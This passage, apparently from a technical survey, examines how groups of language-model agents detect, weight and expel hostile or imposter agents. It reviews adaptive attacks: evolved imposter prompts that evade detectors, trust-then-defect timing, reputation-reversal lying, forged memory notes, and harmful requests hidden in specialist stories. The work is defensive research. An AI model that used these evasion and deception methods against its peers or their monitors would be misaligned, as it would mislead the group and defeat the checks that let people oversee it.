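Even a detector that doesn't confuse dissent with hostility will mostly flag honest agents if attackers are rare. Suppose one of twenty agents is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile agents and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. On average, it flags 0.9 hostile agents and 1.9 honest ones, so about 68% of the agents it flags are honest. In a group of eight with three attackers, the same detector would flag 2.7 hostile agents and 0.5 honest ones, and only 16% of the flagged agents would be honest. Tests with many attackers therefore make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in a group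 with few.

Lowering a flagged agent's weight is a reasonable first response to such weak evidence. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time if it is honest, but there is a 32% chance it is hostile and always wrong. Its answer then has a 61% chance of being right, so its log-odds weight should drop from 2.20 to 0.45. Expelling it would make sense only if keeping a hostile agent did at least 2.1 times as much harm as losing an honest one.

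A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. On average, 0.81 hostile agents and 0.19 honest ones would fail both checks, so 81% of agents flagged twice would be hostile. Running the same detector again on similar messages is much less informative, because an honest agent with an unusual style would probably fail both times.

Permanent expulsion also lets false alarms accumulate. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents chose chess moves by discussion and vote. In some games, one agent secretly argued for bad moves. A separate 3-billion-parameter model read the discussion and estimated which agent was the imposter. The researchers measured the team's final position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

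| Condition | Median final position |
|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 |
| Imposter, no defense | −284.5 |
| Imposter, agents see the detector's estimates before voting | +30.5 |
| Imposter, software silently expels any agent rated above 50% | +262 |

Expulsion restored the team's performance to roughly the level it reached without an imposter. The detector flagged the imposter in only 34% of its turns, but one flag per game was enough to expel it. The software expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after an average of seven decisions, and expelled only one honest agent across all 20 games.

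That result depends on a very low rate of false alarms. A large model prompted with marked examples instead flagged 6–13% of honest agents. If false alarms occurred independently on 6% of turns, an honest agent would have a 35% chance of being expelled within seven turns. The experiment also covers only one model and one game, in which a chess engine could score every decision.

Showing the estimates to the agents also caused harm. In games without an imposter, the report almost always gave every teammate a near-zero probability of being one. Agents that had recommended the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report. Some agents took the low probabilities as evidence that their teammates were competent, so a detector can lead a lone correct dissenter to give in even without flagging it.

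### When isolation stops the evidence

Isolation can also prevent a group from finding out whether its suspicion was right. Chard and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated agents that followed fixed rules. Each agent repeatedly chose a peer, gave it a task and rated the result. The ratings went into a shared Beta score, which the software pulled toward 0.5 when evidence was scarce. The researchers compared three ways of choosing a peer by how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of these agents found with the share of accusations that were right, with 1 being perfect.

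| How agents choose a peer | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The hard filter fails because it stops sending tasks to low-rated agents, so nobody can rate them again. With r as the mean of the Beta distribution and m as the amount of evidence, the score is

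c × r + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = m/(m + 5).

After a single bad rating, a new agent has r = 1/3 and c = 1/6. Its score is therefore 0.47, and the filter excludes it. One rating is too little evidence to tell a liar from an honest agent that a hostile peer has slandered. Waiting doesn't help, because as the rating fades, the score rises toward 0.5 without reaching it and the confidence falls toward zero.

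If applied strictly, the filter also excludes good agents that have been idle. An agent with ten perfect ratings has a confidence of 0.67, but with the system's standard half-life of three days, its confidence drops below 0.2 after nine idle days.

Choosing peers in proportion to their scores wastes few tasks by comparison. If nine peers have a score of 0.9 and a liar has 0.1, the liar receives about 12 of every 1,000 tasks, compared with 100 under random choice. Those 12 tasks keep its score up to date. Agents that answered correctly at first and then turned bad went through a cycle under this rule. They lost most of their traffic, regained some as the bad ratings faded, and then failed and lost it again. The scores identified 95% of them within the simulated period.

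More traffic helps only if most of the ratings are honest. Random choice exposed colluding cliques, but detection collapsed once they were no longer a minority. Agents that gave every peer the lowest rating caused almost no false accusations when there were few of them. When they approached half the group, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents, so expelling every flagged agent would have left a mostly dishonest group.

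A voting group can protect itself from a suspect agent and still learn about it. The software can keep asking the suspect the same questions as the other agents, hide its answers from them, give its vote zero weight, and score those answers whenever the correct ones become known. This requires only extra model calls. Protecting the group while learning about the suspect is harder when agents delegate real work, because a wrong result does damage before anyone can rate it. The group can then use test tasks, as Mittal suggests for agents in general. In both cases, the suspect's weight should start low when it returns, in case it behaved well only to be readmitted.

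## Adversaries that adjust to the defense

An agent that behaves well only to regain its vote is adjusting to the group's defense. Attackers can also reword their messages, state a different level of confidence, wait for a better moment or coordinate with accomplices. Most experiments on groups of language-model agents have used attackers with a fixed plan, so they measure how well a defense handles that plan. An adaptive evaluation tests a defense against an adaptive adversary, which knows or learns how the defense works.

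### What an adaptive evaluation has to specify

The word "adaptive" can describe very different attackers, so an evaluation has to state four things:

- What the attacker knows. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, study a team of robots that surveys an area. An attacker controls one of them. It knows the team's detectors, their settings and the communication network, but not which of its measurements the other robots will repeat.
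- What it observes during the attack. G might see only the group's final answer, or also every message and its own trust weight.
- How many tries it has, and whether it can learn from the failed ones.
- What it may change. This can include the content of its messages, its stated confidence, its timing and its coordination with other agents.

What an attacker is allowed to change can alone decide whether the attack succeeds. An attacker that can change only its stated confidence can defeat CP-WBFT, which follows the most confident agent, but gains nothing against SAC, which ignores stated confidence.

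Some researchers call an attacker adaptive even if it can adjust in only one way. The attackers in the MiniRep tests, for example, changed only which of them attacked. Abedini and colleagues tested an attacker that changed only its timing, earning trust during the warm-up before attacking. This alone defeated the frozen weights on all five models, but random checks after the warm-up restored much of the protection.

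Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describes an adaptive adversary that can manipulate claims, confidence and verification. The experiments, however, used three fixed plans: one agent planted false claims in the first round, two agents pushed the same false claims, or the verifier was biased toward accepting unsupported claims. The defense lowers an agent's trust weight when the verifier rejects its claims. With this defense, accuracy was 99.1% without an attack. It was lowest under the biased verifier, at 81.2%, compared with 75.0% without any defense.

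### The precedent from federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together by sending updates, which are lists of numbers, to a server that combines them. Researchers replaced the plain average with robust rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which picks an update that lies close to many others. These rules withstood fixed attacks, but researchers published attacks in 2019 and 2020 that were tuned to the rules and got past several of them. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions this history as a warning for groups of language-model agents.

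Attackers can do more damage by tuning their updates to the defense. Suppose eight honest devices send the updates 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for one of the model's numbers, so their mean is 0.5. Two hostile devices join them, and the server drops the two lowest and the two highest values before taking the mean. If the hostile devices send huge random numbers, they pull the result up in some rounds and down in others, but it still averages 0.5 across rounds. If they always send 0.2, the result is 0.42 in every round. After 100 rounds with the same honest updates, the model's number has moved by 42 instead of 50.

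A single vote avoids this build-up. Acharya and colleagues point out that panels of judge models have about 3 to 13 members and decide each case once, while federated learning involves tens to thousands of participants and thousands of rounds. A small shift can still change a single decision if two answers are close, as in the earlier example where two colluding evaluators made the answer 456 win with ordinary-looking scores.

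*When Latent Agents Lie* also notes that agents may have read different documents, so an honest agent can be an outlier because it alone read the relevant one.

### Attackers that learn from failed tries

Much of the evidence on adaptive attacks against language models comes from tests of a single agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes a study by Nasr and colleagues, who tuned attacks to twelve defenses against jailbreaks (messages that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for many of them.

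*AttriGuard* (2026) reports that fixed attacks against one such defense, PIGuard, succeeded in 4.9% of cases. An attacker that could adapt and had up to 200 tries per case succeeded in 52.5%. In the cases where it succeeded, it needed a median of only 4.5 tries.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studied the effect of repeated tries more closely. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or deciding whether to accept a paper. The attacker writes part of the defender's input, and a program checks whether the defender's output breaks the scenario's rule. The attacker has up to 15 tries and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts fresh each time.

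Across 945 contests, attacks on the three defenders succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round and in 7.9% to 16.8% by round 15. These figures are cumulative, so the increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. An attacker with a constant 1.2% chance per try would also succeed in about 17% of contests after 15 tries.

A separate test gives better evidence of learning. On three scenarios, attackers that remembered their earlier tries and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this memory succeeded in none of 36. Both were limited to 15 tries.

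Memory also helped the defender. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests when the defender could see the earlier rounds, compared with 57.4% when it could not. A group that restarts its agents for every question loses this advantage unless other software keeps a record of suspicious messages.

Jain and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph instructing the defender to prefer the original task over later additions that contradicted it. On six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 40.7% to 25.9%. In one scenario, attacks that relied on a false claim of authority had succeeded 13 times out of 45, and none were observed to succeed with the added paragraph, but it had no effect on the theft of a password. The attackers in this test were all copies of Opus, and other attackers may find different weaknesses. In the main experiment, the three attacker models together found about twice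 as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many contests.

### An imposter that evolves

Le Mercier and colleagues placed an evolving attacker in a team of agents playing chess. The attacker's prompt had ten adjustable features, such as its persona and the way it undermined the leading move. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful settings, searched for strategies that harmed the team's position and evaded detectors trained on earlier strategies.

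The search produced 240 strategies. The resulting benchmark, GAMBIT, contains 37,352 labeled examples, one for each of the four agents on about 9,300 turns. The researchers trained detectors on 178 early strategies and tested them on 62 later ones.

In one test, a detector based on pairs of words had an F1 score of 0.99 on the early strategies and 0.02 after the imposter evolved to evade it. (A detector of the same type scored 0.41 on the later strategies in the main comparison, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up.) The 3-billion-parameter model that Le Mercier and colleagues chose as their detector scored 0.62. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the players, scored 0.51 as an untrained judge and missed 61% of the imposters. Its most common mistake was to trust an agent that seemed to argue sincerely for a plausible move.

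Evolution also made the imposter more harmful. Early strategies left the team a median of 116 centipawns behind, while the later ones, which were used in the expulsion test, left it 284.5 behind. When a poor but honest player replaced one of the agents, the team still finished 91 ahead, so deception did much more harm than weak play.

Warning the agents that one of them might be an imposter had mixed effects. Warned teams finished a median of 72 centipawns ahead against the early imposter and 145 ahead against the later one, so the later strategies had no advantage against warned teams. The search may have tuned them to teams that had not been warned. But when there was no imposter, the warning reduced the team's median lead from 198 to 46.5 centipawns, because honest agents accused one another and sometimes themselves. Based roughly on these medians, a warning is worthwhile only if a later-stage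 imposter is present in more than about a quarter of games.

Warnings can also help the imposter. If agents discuss their suspicions in front of it, it can read why they suspect it and adjust. A separate detector reveals at most its decision, which is one reason Le Mercier and colleagues prefer to have software expel suspects silently.

Because imposters can keep changing their strategy, the researchers also measured how quickly a detector could adapt. They gave it ten imposter examples and ten honest ones from a new strategy and adjusted only the small part of the model that makes the final classification. The average F1 score rose by 0.19, with improvements on 43 of the 62 strategies. The same model with ordinary training gained only 0.03. However, someone must first identify ten examples from the new imposter, which is much harder for a group that doesn't know who is lying than for researchers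 who planted the imposter.

The imposter could not learn during a game, because the agents did not see earlier turns. The results therefore concern an attacker that prepares against a defense in advance.

Le Mercier and colleagues write that no earlier detector had been tested against an imposter that adapts to evade detection, but there was at least one small exception. Miao and colleagues had tested BlindGuard against an attacker instructed to make its reasoning resemble that of a correct answer. BlindGuard still detected the attacker well, but the test used a single hand-written change to the attack and did not search for one that evaded detection.

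### Stronger judges and predictable liars

Using stronger models as judges to keep up with adaptive attackers can make a group more vulnerable. In *The Capability Paradox*, Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which worker agents assess a request and report to a manager, which decides whether to carry it out. The attacker hid harmful requests in stories from specialist fields. Over 42,000 trials with 12 manager models, the attack's average success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable.

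The stronger workers were more likely to interpret the stories as legitimate and wrote more assertive reports, which the managers took as a reason to act. In the larger of two analyses, this certainty accounted for 74% of the effect. The attacker could get an honest agent to express confidence on its behalf, so ignoring a sender's claims about its own confidence doesn't fully protect a group from misplaced confidence.

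Giving the workers safety instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Pairing workers with different areas of competence reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 2.0% and hardly affected harmless tasks. An attacker that knew about the pairing would need a story that convinced both workers.

*AIP*, an open-source project with the slogan "Liars Are Information", proposes using hostile answers instead of discarding them. If a question has two possible answers, an agent that always lies is as informative as one that is always right. The log-odds rule already does this by giving such an agent a negative weight.

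The project plans to test its method against six types of attack and a bandit adversary, a program that tries several behaviors and increasingly repeats the ones that work. It hopes to show that the method's accuracy rises as more agents lie, but so far it has published a design and a plan for storing honest answers, and no experimental results.

An adaptive liar can exploit this method by building a reputation for lying and then telling the truth, which is a trust-then-defect attack in reverse. Suppose G lies on nine out of ten ordinary questions and gets a log-odds weight of −2.20. If G then correctly answers 476 to the ticket question, the group counts its vote as strong evidence for 456. The group can prevent this by never letting a weight fall below zero, but then it learns nothing from liars. Reversal also works less well when there are many possible answers, because knowing that 456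 is wrong doesn't reveal which other total is right.

### The signal behind each defense

Every defense needs a signal that distinguishes good answers or agents from bad ones. The table shows which signal each main defense uses, whether an attacker can influence that signal, and how researchers have tested the defense against attackers tuned to it.

| Defense | Signal | Can an attacker influence it? | Tested against a tuned attacker? |
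|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Number of matching votes | Yes, by persuading honest agents or adding identities | A proof covers any attacker within the fault bound, but only for agreement |
| Certified semantic agreement | Similarity of written reasons | Yes, by its wording | Yes, and most attacks in a pilot entered the certified core |
| Geometric median | Evaluators' scores | Yes, through hostile evaluators | Partly, with some plausible false scores |
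| CP-WBFT, prompt version | Stated confidence | Yes, directly | Yes, by an agent claiming certainty, and accuracy collapsed in most tests |
| SAC | The receiver's own score | Yes, by its wording | Partly, by a model trained to persuade, which did great harm |
| Frozen warm-up weights | Answers to test questions | Yes, by answering correctly until the test ends | Yes, and they failed on all five models |
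| Credibility scoring | A judge's view of past contributions | Yes, by its wording and early good behavior | No |
| DynaTrust | Jurors' risk estimates | Yes, by its wording | No |
| MiniRep | A verifier's estimate and past answers | Yes, by its wording and timing | Partly, with adjusted timing but not wording |
| BlindGuard | Embeddings of messages | Yes, by its wording | Partly, with one hand-written change, which it withstood |
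| Chess detector | Text of the discussion | Yes, by its wording | Yes, with evolved strategies, and expulsion restored the team's play |
| Weighted majority algorithm | The right answer, revealed after each question | No | A proof covers every attacker, if one agent stays good |
| Repeated measurements | Another robot's measurement | No, unless it controls that robot | A proof limits the damage from attackers that avoid alarms |

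The table can't rank the defenses by performance. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that 13 computed an attack success rate but used the term for different events. A rate of 60% might mean 60% of messages in one study and 60% of whole runs in another. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, so attackers could not adapt by bringing in more agents.

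The table suggests that a defense's strength depends on how little an attacker can control the signal it uses. The last two defenses have guarantees about errors, even against an attacker that knows every detail, because the attacker does not produce their signals. A quorum guarantees agreement, but not that the agreed answer is true. The other defenses rely on text, numbers that agents supply, or a record that an attacker can build deliberately, so an attacker that knows what they measure can look for behavior that scores well.

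*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) compares the two kinds of signal using a single agent whose memory records which safety steps it has completed. An attacker adds false notes to that memory. Once the attacker adapted, a filter that examined the notes' wording was no better than no defense. The successful notes were ordinary sentences that an honest agent could have written, so a stricter filter would also have rejected genuine ones. Checking whether the step had actually taken place let no false notes through, with an upper confidence bound of 1.3% on the rate at which they got through.

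The difference was smaller in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), where a text-based defense weakened only modestly against adaptive attackers. The successful attacks changed the task or the output format, but none gained the system's authority, which a separate, proven boundary protected.

A signal that looks independent may still depend on the attacker. If G supplies the calculation 12 × 40 × 0.95, a calculator will return 456 even if G misstated the ticket terms. The check has to start from the terms themselves. It also has to cover the claim in question. For example, evidence that a safety test ran doesn't show that it was the right test.

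For many questions, no such signal exists. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends limiting what agents can do, so that security doesn't depend on trusting them. Whatever a hostile agent writes, it can't send a secret over a network connection that the software doesn't provide. These limits protect the group from harmful actions, but they don't help it choose between the answers 476 and 456.

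### When a higher cost is enough

A defense that an adaptive attacker can eventually defeat may still be useful if failed attempts make attacks too expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of getting the agent expelled, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying has a 25% chance of succeeding before it is expelled. If new identities are free, its owner can keep replacing expelled agents until one succeeds. If each identity costs $11, a success costs $44 on average, which deters only attackers who expect to gain less than that.

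Failed attempts hinder an attacker much less if it can practice elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences and found that 67% of the replays worked against the same model, compared with 12% against other models. An attacker with access to the group's model can therefore make its mistakes in private, then use an attack that has already worked. Keeping the choice of model secret helps more in some cases than in others. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, while those developed against Gemini worked in only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

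Searching for attacks can also be cheap. Le Mercier and colleagues spent about $1,100 on model calls to generate their whole benchmark. That cost might deter an attacker who stands to gain little, such as someone cheating on a concert ticket, but not one who wants to steal a large sum.

In Anand and Pappas's robot team, a defender can calculate how checking limits an attacker. A robot can repeat a neighbor's measurement, but this uses up part of its budget for surveying new places. Suppose the hostile robot has three neighbors, and each makes two checks, choosing at random from 20 unconfirmed records. The chance that at least one of them checks a particular false record is

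1 − (1 − 1/20)⁶ = 26%.

If the attacker is willing to cause half an extra alarm on average, and a check almost always exposes a large lie, the attacker can tell about two large lies. If each neighbor makes six checks, the chance of a check rises to 60%, and the attacker can tell fewer than one on average. Above a certain level of checking, the attacker does more damage with small errors that resemble measurement noise, so checking limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

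This calculation assumes that the honest robots make the planned number of checks and don't choose which records to check based on the reported values. In Anand and Pappas's experiments, language models showed no bias in choosing which records to check, but the number they checked was unpredictable. Having the surrounding software set that number would be safer.

A limit on average damage is useful when errors are small and the group can correct them, as with a few wrong points on a map. It protects much less when one successful attack can cause irreversible harm, such as deleting the only usable backup.
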